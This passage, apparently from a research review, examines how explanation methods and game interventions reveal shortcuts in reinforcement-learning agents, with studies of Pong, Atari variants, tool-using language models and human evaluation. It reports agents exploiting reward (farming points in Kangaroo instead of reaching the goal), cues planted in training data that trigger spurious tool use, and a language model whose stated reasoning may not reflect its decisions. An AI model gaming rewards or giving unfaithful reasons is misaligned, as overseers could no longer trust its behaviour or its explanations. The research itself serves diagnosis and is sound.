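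Suppose the draft includes the claim that the agent made a stone pickaxe to gather iron. FAX can remove everything related to iron from the state and run the policy again. If the agent still makes the pickaxe, FAX treats the claim as refuted and removes or rewrites it. If the action changes as the claim predicts, FAX can keep the claim. If the test is invalid or ambiguous, FAX omits the claim or marks it as uncertain.

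| Method | Faithfulness | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs of the explanation tools, shown directly | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Language model without tools | 0.14 | 0.99 |
| Language model with tools | 0.18 | 0.99 |
| Planned tool use and a draft, without testing | 0.17 | 0.99 |
| The same, after general reflection on the draft | 0.18 | 0.96 |
| FAX | 0.46 | 0.97 |

Every language-model method wrote fluently, so users could not have told from the writing which explanations were faithful. When Kim and colleagues scored different continuations of the same drafts together, FAX scored 0.22 higher than asking the model to reflect on its draft (95% interval 0.16 to 0.28), and reflection did no better than leaving the draft alone. Testing improved scores most on "why" questions, from 0.13 to 0.54.

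Kim and colleagues warn that 0.46 is the share of correct predictions under this particular procedure, not the share of statements in an explanation that are true. It is mainly useful for comparing methods. The evaluator also bases its tests on each explanation's claims, so an explanation that makes a few simple claims may face easier tests than one that describes a broad strategy. They suggest adding a fixed set of test states that doesn't depend on the explanation.

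The score also depends on the evaluator. With a smaller language model as the evaluator, FAX scored 0.28 but still beat the other methods. All the evaluators came from the same model family as the system writing the explanations, and no people took part. Kim and colleagues did not compare FAX with a method that could query the policy equally often without testing specific claims, so some of the gain may come from more information about the policy.

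Another problem is that FAX and the benchmark both edit states. An explanation from FAX can report what the policy did after a certain edit, and the evaluator may then propose that same edit as a test. In the experiment with standard datasets, Kim and colleagues gave less credit for predictions that copied an edit from the explanation, but they don't describe doing this for Crafter.

FAX can also reject a true claim when the policy has a backup feature, as vehicle B does with the road sign, unless it removes both features together.

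Finally, the score doesn't record whether an explanation identified the planted preference. An explanation of Pacifist could contain several correct predictions about gathering wood and never mention that the policy avoids fighting.

### A prompt cue that triggers the wrong tool

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, planted cues in the training data of a language model that learned through reinforcement learning when to use a web search or a Python interpreter. The data had 500 factual questions, which usually call for a search, and 500 mathematics problems, which usually call for Python. In the main experiments, they added a cue to all the questions of one type, such as a line that looked like a reference to a web index. The cue's content had no bearing on whether the question needed a tool.

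They detected the shortcut by giving the agent each mathematics problem with and without the cue and measuring how much more often it searched the web when the cue was there. They made the same comparison for the untrained model and for one trained without the cue, since the text of the cue might itself encourage searching. They used no saliency maps or other post-hoc explanations.

The agent trained with the web-index cue searched on 40.1% of simple arithmetic word problems when the cue was present and 0.9% when it was absent. For the model trained without the cue, the difference was only 1.4 percentage points. The first agent's accuracy was almost the same with and without the cue (83.0% and 84.4%), so someone looking only at its answers would have missed the shortcut.

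Yang and colleagues planted programming-related cues in the mathematics problems, but these didn't produce a comparable increase in Python use. During training, the agent had become much better at the factual questions but had hardly improved at mathematics. The researchers suggest that a shortcut forms only once the agent has learned to use the tool well. The meaning of the cue seems to matter too, because moving the programming cues to the factual questions had at most a small effect.

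They also varied how reliably one cue went with factual questions, and tested the agent on harder mathematics problems.

| Share of cued training questions that were factual | Extra searches caused by the cue (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 21.7 |
| 90% | 12.1 |
| 80% | 11.7 |
| 70% | 0.0 |
| 60% | 1.4 |
| 50% | 2.1 |

The shortcut largely disappears between 80% and 70%. This result does not establish a general safety threshold, because it comes from one cue, one 7-billion-parameter model, and a single 30-step training run at each level. Yang and colleagues leave open whether it holds elsewhere.

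Researchers have independently confirmed that the agents in this experiment use a shortcut, and a proper test of explanations needs such agents. The experiment doesn't show whether an explanation would have found the cue, however. The paired prompts worked because the researchers already knew which words to remove.

### Wrong features that nobody planted

In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020), Michaud, Gleave and Russell studied learned reward functions rather than policies, and found shortcuts they hadn't planted. Designers use a learned reward function, a network that estimates how much reward an agent should get, when they cannot write the reward as a formula. The researchers trained these networks on examples labelled with the true reward, so they could compare each network's behaviour with the rule it was supposed to learn.

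In one small grid world, the agent earns 1 point when it covers a goal block. To compute this reward properly, a network has to find the goal in the picture from before the move and check whether the agent covers it afterwards. But gradient saliency maps showed that the network responded almost entirely to the picture from after the move. Michaud and colleagues guessed that it was only checking whether a goal was still visible, and giving a point if none was.

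They tested this by making new pictures. When they removed the goal, the network gave a reward of about 1, although the agent had reached nothing. When they added a second goal and placed the agent on one of them, the network gave a reward of about 0. With many goals on the screen, the reward was negative.

In the Atari game Seaquest, a saliency map made by blurring showed that the network was responding to the score display. The score changes as soon as the player earns a point, so the network could use the display to predict the reward without learning how the game works. Removing the display made the network's predictions much noisier. In Breakout, the display updates one step too late to be useful, and the network responded mainly to the ball.

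These results are encouraging for explanations because the maps led the researchers to shortcuts they hadn't expected. But it helped that the researchers knew the exact rule for the reward, so they could recognise a map that didn't fit it, and that the features were simple and clearly visible. Integrated Gradients, Shapley values and several other methods they tried performed poorly in this setting.

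Finding the wrong feature didn't show how much harm it would do. In a version of the grid world with two goals, the network's rewards were badly wrong, but a policy trained on them did almost as well as one trained on the true reward. A policy can learn the right behaviour from rewards with the wrong values, as long as better outcomes still earn more than worse ones.

### From known cues to unknown ones

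Saliency maps exposed shortcuts most successfully when the cue was visible and the researchers could compare the map with something, such as a control agent or the exact rule for the reward. The students in the hint-pixel study succeeded even though they were not experts and apparently did not know what the pixels meant, but they too saw a sound agent beside the faulty one. A developer with one finished policy usually has no sound agent for comparison and no exact rule for the right action in each state.

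Knowing the cue also helps researchers before they look at an explanation, because they can choose inputs that contain it and vary it separately from everything else. FAX automates some of this work, but it tests only the claims in its draft. If neither the explanation tools nor the language model suggests a shortcut, FAX won't test for it, and the final explanation will leave it out.

Success with planted cues is therefore fairly good evidence that a method can confirm a suspicion, but much weaker evidence that it can find a shortcut nobody suspects. To measure the second ability, one team could plant cues in some agents but not others, and another team could audit the agents one at a time without knowing which had planted cues. Some of the cues should be features that belong in the game, such as an opponent's paddle, because a strip of odd pixels looks suspicious on its own.

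## Changing the game to test an explanation

Blurring the ball in a frame of Pong changes the network's input but not the ball's position in the game. In a state intervention, the researcher changes that position and the game renders a new frame, so every object stays intact and play can continue from the new state.

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, set out why the difference matters. The game's state determines the picture, and the picture determines the network's output. Saliency methods alter the picture alone, which can produce images that the game would never draw. Atrey and colleagues distinguish three types of change:

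- A *distortion* alters the pixels but not the state of the game. Blurring is an example.
- A *semantics-preserving* change alters the state but keeps the concept that the researcher is interested in. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock bricks out of a wall, a mirror image of the wall still has a gap in it.
- A *fat-hand* change alters the state and also disturbs relevant things that the researcher did not mean to touch. For example, teleporting the player changes its distance from every enemy at once.

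The most useful change for finding a shortcut alters only the suspected feature, so it doesn't fit neatly into any of these types. Atrey and colleagues make such a change when they alter the score display in a game.

### From a saliency map to a claim that could be false

Atrey and colleagues reviewed 90 papers and found that 11 of them made a total of 46 claims about agents based on saliency maps. The papers treated the bright areas as the agent's focus in all 46 claims, and went on to explain its behaviour in 40. Only three claims came with any further experiment. The other 43 include Greydanus and colleagues' conclusion that their Pong agent had overfitted to one opponent.

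Some claims were hard to test. One paper reported that a Seaquest agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy, and it is unclear what observation would count against this. By contrast, Annasamy and Sycara could test their suspicion that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised its route. They placed an extra pellet right beside a path the agent had taken in training, and the agent ignored the pellet and repeated its old moves.

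To encourage more tests like that one, Atrey and colleagues recommend writing each claim in a fixed form:

$$\text{concept } X \text{ is salient} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{the agent has learned } R, \text{ which produces behaviour } B$$

In Breakout, a ball that gets through the wall of bricks can bounce around behind it and remove many bricks. A researcher who sees that the bricks are salient might claim that the agent has learned to recognise a partly finished tunnel through the wall and therefore aims the ball there. The researcher can test this claim by changing the game in a way that should not matter if the agent has learned to recognise such tunnels, then checking whether the expected pattern remains.

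Researchers changed the game to test explanations of agents trained to play Breakout and Amidar. They used ToyBox, a set of rewritten Atari games whose state a researcher can edit.

In Breakout, the saliency map was bright around the tunnel. If this was because the agent had learned to recognise tunnels, as the popular explanation claimed, the bright area should have moved with the tunnel when the researchers shifted the wall sideways. Instead, it faded when they shifted the wall left and grew stronger when they shifted it right. Moving the ball and paddle left as well did not restore the original pattern. The tunnel's location evidently affected the map, so the explanation did not hold for tunnels in general. The experiment measured only the map, not how often the agent hit the ball into the relocated tunnel, so it does not show whether the agent was aiming.

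In Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's character. Because the game is deterministic, an agent that always plays the same way could use the score as a clock to determine its next move, which would be a case of policy confounding. The researchers altered the displayed score in four ways: resetting it to 0 every 5 to 20 steps, replacing it with a random number at similar intervals, fixing it for the whole game, and starting it at 3,000 and counting down.

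These changes reduced the agent's reward by differing amounts, usually because it died early, but the saliency of the score over time stayed close to normal. For saliency maps made by masking whole objects, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.041 to 0.274. The paper's text describes all but one of these correlations as statistically insignificant, but in its appendix only the 0.041, for the fixed score, is insignificant. The correlations are weak either way, so this discrepancy hardly affects the argument.

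Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps cannot be trusted to reflect causal relationships between concepts and behaviour. The Amidar result seems slightly more favourable to the maps. They marked the score as important, and altering the score did hurt the agent's performance, so they correctly revealed its reliance on a feature that few designers would want it to use. But they could not show how the agent used the score or which alterations would do the most damage.

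In the third case, the maps seemed to show enemies in Amidar becoming more salient as they got closer, which suggested that the agent had learned to spot nearby enemies and avoid them. But when the researchers moved the enemies closer or farther away, saliency had almost no correlation with distance (between −0.063 and 0.039 for each of the five enemies). Maps made by blurring did show a modest tendency for closer enemies to be more salient in recorded play, with correlations from −0.19 to −0.32. After the researchers moved the enemies, a clear tendency remained for only one of the five, and it was weak (−0.126).

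The agent may still have avoided nearby enemies, because this experiment also measured saliency and not movement.

These experiments covered two games and one training algorithm, but they remain a standard reference. Saulières directs readers to them for a detailed analysis of saliency maps for agents. Later researchers have mostly measured the agent's outputs or score after a change to the game, rather than whether a map looks the same.

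Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, also write down the expected result as an inequality before testing it. Their agent plays Crafter, where collecting a diamond requires an iron pickaxe. They examined the network's estimate V of future reward. If it reflects this rule, a state with both the diamond and the pickaxe should have a higher value than the same state with either or both missing:

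$$V(\text{diamond, pickaxe}) > \max\{V(\text{diamond only}),\ V(\text{pickaxe only}),\ V(\text{neither})\}$$

This held in 95.6% of the test states, compared with the 25% that random values would give. The test left out states in which the agent was carrying the materials to make a pickaxe, since a diamond would be valuable there even if the agent had no pickaxe.

The researchers also found that the network used the agent's inventory to estimate how much reward was left. The game rewards each achievement only once, and this agent has no memory, so its inventory is a good indicator of what it has already done. When they swapped the inventories of early and late states, the late inventory lowered the estimated value of both states in 89.1% of pairs. Relying on the inventory works in normal play, but an agent that started with a full inventory would probably underestimate the reward still available.

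These tests concern the agent's predictions of reward, not its choice of actions.

### The shortcut in Pong

The best-documented case of an agent learning a shortcut that researchers did not plant comes from the real game of Pong. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (Dillies, Blüml and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent trained with PPO that reaches the maximum score. When the researchers hide the opponent, the agent moves down and misses a ball that it could have reached. In normal play, its saliency map highlights the ball and both paddles, so a viewer would naturally suppose that the agent is tracking the ball and trying to hit it past the opponent.

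Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, had discovered the problem with a different kind of agent. Their SCoBots (Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents) make decisions in stages that a person can read:

1. An extractor lists the objects on the screen and their properties, such as position and size. In most of the experiments, this list came from the game's memory.
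2. Fixed formulas compute relations between the objects, such as the vertical distance between two of them.
3. A small neural network learns to choose actions from these properties and relations, using PPO.
4. An algorithm called VIPER converts the trained network into a decision tree, which then plays the game.

In a skiing game, for instance, the decision tree steers right when the skier is more than 15 pixels horizontally from the left flag.

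In Pong, the tree chose its move from the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. This led the researchers to examine the opponent. They let a random agent play for 100,000 frames, recorded positions every ten frames, and found a correlation of 0.996 between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle. They suggest that agents may even prefer to follow the paddle because the ball flickers on the screen.

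A path through the tree shows exactly what the SCoBot computes, because the tree is the policy. The agents that play from images are separately trained networks, so the tree doesn't explain them. It only gave the researchers a suspicion about those agents, which they had to test by changing the game.

The first of two changes, called NoEnemy, makes the opponent invisible but lets it keep playing. Scores fell to about the level of random play for the image-based agents and for SCoBots that had access to the opponent's position. This is strong evidence that the agents need to see the opponent, but NoEnemy is a distortion in the sense of Atrey and colleagues, since only the picture changes. An agent that followed the ball might also fail if the missing paddle confused its network.

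The other change, LazyEnemy, is a better test because every object stays visible. The opponent stops moving after it returns the ball and starts again after the agent hits it back, so the opponent's paddle no longer shows where the ball is going while the ball approaches the agent. To program this without the game's source code, the researchers found the memory cell that stores the ball's horizontal speed. Whenever this value indicated that the ball was heading for the agent, they overwrote the opponent's vertical position with its previous value.

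*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) reports LazyEnemy scores for a range of agents that had not trained on the changed game. A Pong score is the agent's points minus the opponent's, and ranges from −21 to 21.

| Player | Ordinary Pong | Opponent stops moving |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| C51 (a variant of DQN) | 5 | −13 |
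| i-DQN (a variant of DQN) | 19 | −18 |
| MDQN (a variant of DQN) | 20 | −16 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| PPO, with the background removed from the image | 18 | 12 |
| IMPALA (another training method) | 9 | 6 |
| People with little practice | −15.2 | −12.2 |
| Random play | −20.6 | −20.6 |

Five agents' scores collapsed, but IMPALA and the PPO agent that saw only the objects mostly kept theirs, so the shortcut is common but not inevitable. Agents with the same training score can also perform very differently when the game changes. The two PPO agents both scored 18 in ordinary Pong but ended up 27 points apart in the changed game.

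Delfosse and colleagues repaired their own agent by removing the opponent from its list of objects and retraining it. The new SCoBot scored 17.5 in ordinary Pong, compared with 17.2 for the old one, and it could also play when the opponent was invisible. So the agent did not need the opponent's position to play well. The repair has a drawback in principle, because the agent can no longer see where the opponent is when choosing a shot. It also requires a list of named objects to edit, which an agent that plays from images doesn't have.

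Dillies and colleagues point out that a list of objects was not enough to prevent the shortcut, because the two heights are as strongly correlated in the list as on the screen. The same correlation also caused an error in their own software, COMET, which is meant to recover a game's rules by fitting formulas to values recorded from its memory. COMET used the ball's vertical speed as the speed of the opponent's paddle, because the two speeds match in most frames and this was simpler than the true rule. Among other remedies, they suggest changing the ball's speed in memory and checking whether the paddle's movement changes directly.

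### Making Atari games easier

LazyEnemy belongs to HackAtari, a collection of more than 224 changes to 33 Atari games. Blüml and colleagues used HackAtari to check whether agents rely on shortcuts in other games too. Earlier studies had mostly tested agents on harder versions of their games, where a lower score might just reflect the extra difficulty. Blüml and colleagues therefore looked for changes that should make a game easier, or at least no harder, for a person.

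They tested six kinds of image-based agent on 17 games, then compared them with people on 15 games, using one change for each. The people practised the original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes, and then played the changed version for 15 minutes. The analysis covers 128 people. Performance change measures the effect after subtracting what random play would score:

$$PC = \frac{(M_{\text{changed}} - R_{\text{changed}}) - (M_{\text{original}} - R_{\text{original}})}{|M_{\text{original}} - R_{\text{original}}|}$$

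where M is the player's score and R is the score from random play. In Pong, this comes to −85% for PPO, −10% for IMPALA and +55% for people.

People did better on the changed version in 13 of the 15 games. Most of the agents did much worse, and even IMPALA, the most robust of the image-based agents, lost more than half its performance in 10 games. The table gives some of the raw scores.

| Game | Change | PPO | IMPALA | People |
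|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | all the cars stand still | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Frostbite | the ice floes line up and stop moving | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 | 1,373 → 7,540 |
| Kangaroo | no monkeys or coconuts | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Breakout | the paddle and ball are red | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |
| Space Invaders | the shields move by three pixels | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |
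| Ms. Pac-Man | a different maze | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

In Freeway, the player has to get a chicken across a road. This should be trivial when the traffic is stopped, but the PPO agent made only about a quarter as many crossings as before.

The comparison with people has some weaknesses. Everyone played the changed version last, so some of the improvement may come from practice. Each game had few players, and the 95% intervals for the two versions of Pong overlap heavily (−18 to −10 and −17 to −6). The sample instruction page for Freeway also states that all the cars have stopped, which the agents had no way of knowing. None of this is likely to explain people's large gains in Frostbite and Kangaroo, or the collapse in the agents' scores.

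Some agents scored higher after some of the changes, so Blüml and colleagues go too far when they conclude that agents are globally incapable of adapting to simpler tasks. In the shooting game Star Gunner, for example, DQN's score rose from about 59,000 to 235,000 when the flying enemies held still.

Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026), in *JAXtari*, ran a similar experiment with a wider set of changes on rebuilt versions of 15 Atari games. PPO agents again did worse on most of the changed games and rarely improved.

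### What a lower score can mean

Blüml and colleagues present these losses as evidence that agents consistently rely on shortcuts. They have good reason to do so for Pong, because a readable policy had pointed to a particular feature and the change broke the link between that feature and the ball. Most of the other changes did not test a specific suspected shortcut, so a lower score could have several causes.

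In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is meant to climb to the top of the screen to rescue her joey, but she can earn more points by staying at the bottom and punching monkeys. Delfosse and colleagues found that agents tend to do this. Removing the monkeys removes both the danger and the agents' main source of points. A score of 0 in this version shows that the agent hasn't learned to reach the joey. But in the original game, the agent may have been using sensible features to pursue the reward it was given, in which case the fault is in the reward.

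A more general problem is that changing the game can make the input unfamiliar to the agent. Recolouring the ball and paddle in Breakout doesn't change how the game works, and the PPO agent receives greyscale images, so it sees only a different shade of grey. Its score still fell from 391 to 4. The agent clearly depends on the shade of these objects, which is a serious weakness. But this doesn't show that it ignored the ball's position in normal play, because it may have been unable to recognise the recoloured ball at all.

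This explanation is still possible even if human players succeed at the changed game. Their success shows that the change hasn't made the game harder for someone who already understands balls, cars and walls, but the same change can still give a network inputs far outside its training data.

A more specific prediction can help distinguish a shortcut from confusion. In the simplified Pong described earlier, policy B follows the opponent's paddle. Another policy follows the ball unless the ball and that paddle are more than four heights apart, in which case it moves down with probability 0.95. Suppose a researcher puts the ball at 7, the opponent's paddle at 2 and the agent's own paddle at 4. Both policies will probably move down, away from the ball, so a miss would not show which policy the agent is using. If the researcher swaps the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle, policy B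 moves up with probability 0.95, while the other policy still moves down with the same probability.

The same test would work in the real game. If an agent relies on the opponent's paddle, moving that paddle up or down should move the agent's own paddle the same way. A lower score shows only that the agent missed more balls. Researchers can also compare this change with an equally unusual one that doesn't affect the suspected link, such as recolouring the opponent. If both changes harm the agent's play equally, the cause is more likely to be that the altered game is unfamiliar.

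A score that doesn't drop much is informative in the same limited way. IMPALA's result suggests that the agent doesn't need the opponent to keep moving while the ball approaches, but it doesn't show how IMPALA would respond to other changes, such as a ball of a different size.

### Which changes researchers can make

Few environments are as easy to edit as these games. Even HackAtari can change only what the game stores in memory. In Kangaroo, it can stop the monkeys from appearing, but it cannot move the ladders, because the game doesn't store their positions in memory.

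*JAXtari* avoids this limit by rewriting more than 45 Atari games from scratch, so that a researcher can move the ladders, redraw the characters or alter the rules in a few lines of code. But small differences between the rewritten games and the originals can disrupt a trained policy, so an auditor can't simply take an agent trained on an original game and test it in the rewritten one. Training a new agent in the rewritten game takes under an hour for 100 million steps from images, but the results then apply to the new agent, not the original one.

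Some researchers build their own game. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* uses a custom version of Pong with two balls. Each ball and paddle has its own colour, and the starting direction is random so that agents can't memorise a sequence of moves. Building the game gives researchers complete control over the environment, but it doesn't help them test an agent that controls a factory or recommends medical treatment. For those agents, they would need a simulator accurate enough for the agent's behaviour in it to be informative.

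Agents with memory are also harder to test. Atrey and colleagues warn that their method would not work well with such agents if the game is changed repeatedly. If a paddle suddenly jumps to a new height, for example, the agent still has the old height in memory and may be responding to the jump rather than to the new height.

Finally, this kind of test works only if someone thinks of the right change. Pong had been a standard test for agents for years, and its opponent was visible in every frame, but Delfosse and colleagues describe the shortcut as previously unknown. They thought of hiding the opponent only after a decision tree had pointed to it. FAX edits game states automatically but has the same limitation.

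A large collection of ready-made changes reduces the need for a good guess. A developer can run an agent through all of them and investigate any sharp drop in performance. Blüml and colleagues warn that developers may start to tune their agents to the collection as it becomes popular, which would make it less useful for diagnosis. They still believe that an agent trained only on the original game is probably pursuing the intended goal if it can handle enough variations. That seems reasonable if the variations are diverse, but an agent could pass them all and still rely on a feature that none of them changes.

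## Whether explanations help people notice a wrong feature

Someone has to look at an explanation and decide whether the agent uses the features its designers intended. A saliency map won't help if people misread it, even if it is faithful, and believing an unfaithful map can do harm.

Some studies of this problem measure how well people do a task with a right answer, such as choosing the better of two agents. Others measure people's opinions, such as whether an explanation helped or whether they trust the agent. The students who compared Breakout agents with and without useful hint pixels had to recognise an unintended feature. The studies below address other questions, so they provide less direct evidence about shortcuts.

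### Clips and saliency maps in Ms. Pac-Man

*Local and global explanations of agent behavior* (Huber, Weitz and colleagues, 2021) tested whether saliency maps help people understand agents that play Ms. Pac-Man. The study used three agents trained with different rewards. One earned the game's ordinary points, one earned reward only for eating power pills, and one lost extra reward whenever a ghost caught it.

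The 133 participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each saw clips either from random moments of play or from important and varied moments chosen by a version of HIGHLIGHTS. Half also saw saliency maps drawn over the clips in green. The maps were made with layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the estimated return of the chosen action among the neurons of each earlier layer in turn until it reaches the pixels.

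Participants selected up to three objects they thought mattered most to each agent's strategy and described the strategy in their own words. They also saw the agents in pairs, chose which one they wanted to play on their behalf, and earned a small bonus if they chose the higher scorer.

| What participants saw | Score for picking objects | Chose the better agent | Satisfaction (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
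| Random clips | 1.50 | 54% | 3.17 |
| Random clips with maps | 0.73 | 65% | 3.12 |
| Important moments | 2.50 | 70% | 3.63 |
| Important moments with maps | 2.55 | 71% | 3.52 |

(The satisfaction ratings are for the task of analysing strategies.)

The choice of clips made more difference than the maps. Among people who saw random clips, those without maps did little better than guessing when they chose between agents. They succeeded 54% of the time, compared with 65% for those with maps, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.062). Among people who saw important moments, those with maps scored higher on their written descriptions, with 2.13 points compared with 1.50 (p = 0.088). But the researchers made nine comparisons between people with and without maps, so one or two results this close to the threshold wouldn't be surprising even if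 the maps had no effect.

Among people who saw random clips, the maps may have lowered the score for picking objects, which fell from 1.50 to 0.73. The researchers tested only for improvement (p = 0.965); a test in the opposite direction would give p of roughly 0.04. Nobody had predicted the drop, so this is weak evidence of harm, but it is at least as strong as the evidence of benefit.

The effect was small partly because many participants seem to have ignored the maps. On average, they mentioned the maps in fewer than one of their three justifications for each task. In a shorter version of the paper from 2022, Huber and colleagues add that maps are harder to interpret for agents than for image classifiers. A classifier's map only has to show the viewer which object led to the label, but with an agent the viewer also has to work out how the highlighted region affects a long-term strategy.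 One participant didn't know whether to prefer an agent that "looked" around the board or one that focused on a small area.

The scores also depend on what the researchers believed about their agents. Two researchers who had been involved in the training wrote the answers that would count as correct before the study began. They had good grounds for their answers about each agent's goal, since the team had chosen the rewards, but a reward doesn't determine which features an agent uses to earn it.

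### Satisfied and wrong

People can be equally satisfied with two explanations even when one leads to much better judgements. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) asked people to give an agent feedback and then judge whether it had improved. The agent moved around a small grid, collecting coloured balls and avoiding lava. In each of five rounds, participants corrected the agent's actions, and the system proposed replacing its policy with whichever of several ready-made policies best matched their corrections. The researchers told participants that an update could make the agent worse.

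The analysis covers 280 people in four groups. One group received only a notice that the agent had changed. The others watched the old and new policies side by side and chose which to keep. One of these three groups watched the policies on the board where they had given feedback, another on a random board, and the third on the board where the two policies' scores differed most.

When the new policy was worse on average over 18 boards, people who saw the board with the biggest difference made the right choice 72.7% of the time, compared with 42.0% for people who saw the familiar board, which is below the 50% expected from guessing. Yet the two groups were about equally satisfied, with average ratings of 4.90 and 4.98. The group with the familiar board gave higher ratings for how well the explanations showed the effect of their feedback (5.06 against 4.55).

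This experiment tested demonstrations of behaviour, not explanations of which features a policy uses. The system also needed the true scores to find the most revealing board, so it could have just reported which policy was better. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat people's satisfaction as a sign that they understand an agent.

The human study of VisionMask measured only participants' opinions of the saliency maps. Zuo and colleagues showed 63 people nine pairs of a game state and an action from Super Mario Bros, Enduro and Seaquest, each with a VisionMask saliency map, and asked whether the maps helped people understand the agent's decisions. They report that over 89% of participants found the maps helpful.

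Zuo and colleagues also write that VisionMask helps users "calibrate appropriate trust". The question they describe cannot show this, because trust is appropriate only if it matches how good the agent is. Someone could find a map very helpful and still form a false belief about the agent.

### Tasks with a right answer

In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) argue that researchers rely too much on ratings of this kind. Ratings record what people think of an explanation, and can depend on who answers and how the researcher words the question. Gyevnar and Towers want researchers to decide what an explanation is for and who will use it, then measure whether it changes what those people can do.

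They propose five measures for explanations meant to help with debugging. The last column of the table shows each one applied to policy B, which follows the opponent's paddle instead of the ball in the simplified Pong.

| Measure | What the participant does | Drawback noted by Gyevnar and Towers | Could it expose policy B's shortcut? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next action | predicts what the agent will do next | can be easy to guess | only where the ball and the opponent's paddle are apart |
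| Goal | picks the agent's overall goal from a list | needs agents trained with different rewards | no, because an agent that follows the ball has the same goal |
| Sub-goal | picks the agent's next short-term aim | nobody agrees on what counts as a sub-goal | perhaps, if the list includes matching the opponent's height |
| Change of state | identifies a change that would alter the action | finding the smallest such change takes a lot of computation | yes, if the options include moving only the opponent's paddle |
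| Time taken | answers while the researcher times them | very noisy | no |

When people work alongside an agent, one suggestion is to measure the team's score, how quickly the team finishes, and how often its members get in each other's way.

A task with a right answer can still fail to show whether people have noticed a shortcut. The problem is the same as with fidelity, because someone who wrongly believes that policy B follows the ball will still predict nearly all of its moves in normal play. It would be better to ask what the agent would do if only the opponent's paddle moved.

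Gyevnar and Towers also recommend including a group that gets no explanation, since people may be able to answer from general knowledge or by guessing. They write that people's confidence should ideally match their performance, because an explanation that leaves people confident and wrong can be worse than no explanation at all.

### Two recent studies of prediction

*ReShap* includes a prediction task with 50 participants. Each received a decision tree that imitates a Ms. Pac-Man agent and the feature values for four game states, and had to predict the tree's action in each state. The study recorded accuracy, response time, and a trust rating from 1 to 5.

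People can do this task accurately by following a decision tree, even if they don't understand the agent. The features are 16 numbers produced by a neural network, with names like F7 and F13 and no known meaning. A participant can correctly check whether F13 is above 0.81 without learning whether the agent is responding to a ghost, a pellet or the score display. The task also treats the tree's action as the correct answer, although the original agent's action can differ.

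The materials are also inconsistent. The printed tree tests F13 first, but the values listed for the four questions cover only features 2, 4 and 12. The tree may have changed after the study.

Zhang and colleagues asked eight experienced strategy-game players to predict what would happen next in MicroRTS, a simple game of building and fighting. CausalXRL gave them a graph of how the numbers of different units affect one another. Each player answered different questions with and without the graph. Without it, they had SHAP values and could look back at earlier states. The players got 8 out of 8 predictions right with the graph and 4 out of 8 without it, and on average they rated their trust in the graphs above 4 out of 5.

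Zhang and colleagues call the study exploratory and say they didn't design it for statistical comparisons. If each expert answered one question under each condition, four did better with the graph and none did worse. A split that lopsided would happen one time in eight if the graph made no difference.

The graph might also help people predict the game without revealing much about the agent. One link runs from the number of barracks to the number of light units, as anyone who knows the rules would expect, because barracks produce those units. An expert could find this link convincing and use it to make good predictions whatever features the policy relied on.

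### When the map shows what the viewer expected

A saliency map that highlights the expected object may be only weak evidence that the agent uses that object, even though the map is reassuring. The evidence is weaker the more often an agent that uses something else would produce the same map.

Suppose half of all high-scoring Pong agents follow the ball and half follow the opponent's paddle. A saliency method highlights the ball for 95% of the ball-followers, but also for 80% of the paddle-followers, perhaps because the ball stands out against the background. The probability that an agent follows the ball, given that its map highlights the ball, is then

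$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.95}{0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 0.80} \approx 0.54$$

The map raises the probability that the agent follows the ball only from 50% to 54%. A viewer who assumes that the method would highlight the ball for just 5% of agents that follow the paddle would put that probability at 95%. These numbers are invented, but the mistake is realistic. The real Pong agent played badly once researchers hid its opponent, and its map in normal play highlighted the ball as well as both paddles.

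People also tend to assume that an agent sees a game as they do. In the Ms. Pac-Man study, people without maps often named Pac-Man as important but didn't identify it as a main source of information for the agent. Huber and colleagues think these participants probably named it because it matters to human players. A map that highlights Pac-Man would seem to confirm that it is important to the agent, whatever the person's reason for thinking so.

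Expectations can also affect which parts of a map researchers test, as with the bush in the Mario example. In a Seaquest example from Zuo and colleagues, the map highlights a shark and the oxygen bar, but the researchers removed only the shark, which a person had already named as the agent's reason for firing.

### Reasons that sound better without being more faithful

Training can make an agent's explanations more plausible without making them more faithful. *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) studies a language model that reads a group conversation and decides whether to speak or stay silent. The model writes its reasoning before deciding, so the reasoning is not a post-hoc explanation, but it may still not reflect what determined the decision.

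The conversations came from scenarios with a known gap, such as a false claim to correct or a term to define, so the agent had an expected reason to speak. Another language model sorted the agent's stated reasons into the same five categories. Agreement with the expected reasons was 0.378 before reinforcement learning, 0.425 after training that rewarded correct decisions, and 0.474 after training with an additional reward meant to encourage faithfulness.

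Mendi and Bent warn against reading this increase as greater faithfulness. The additional reward made a correct decision worth 30% more if cutting the agent's reasoning short would have changed the decision. This was supposed to encourage the agent to rely on what it wrote. But when the researchers replaced the missing part with neutral filler of the same length, even more decisions changed. Much of the effect came from disrupting the usual format, not from losing the content. (Without any written reasoning, the untrained model spoke at 98.9% of the moments when it should have stayed silent.)

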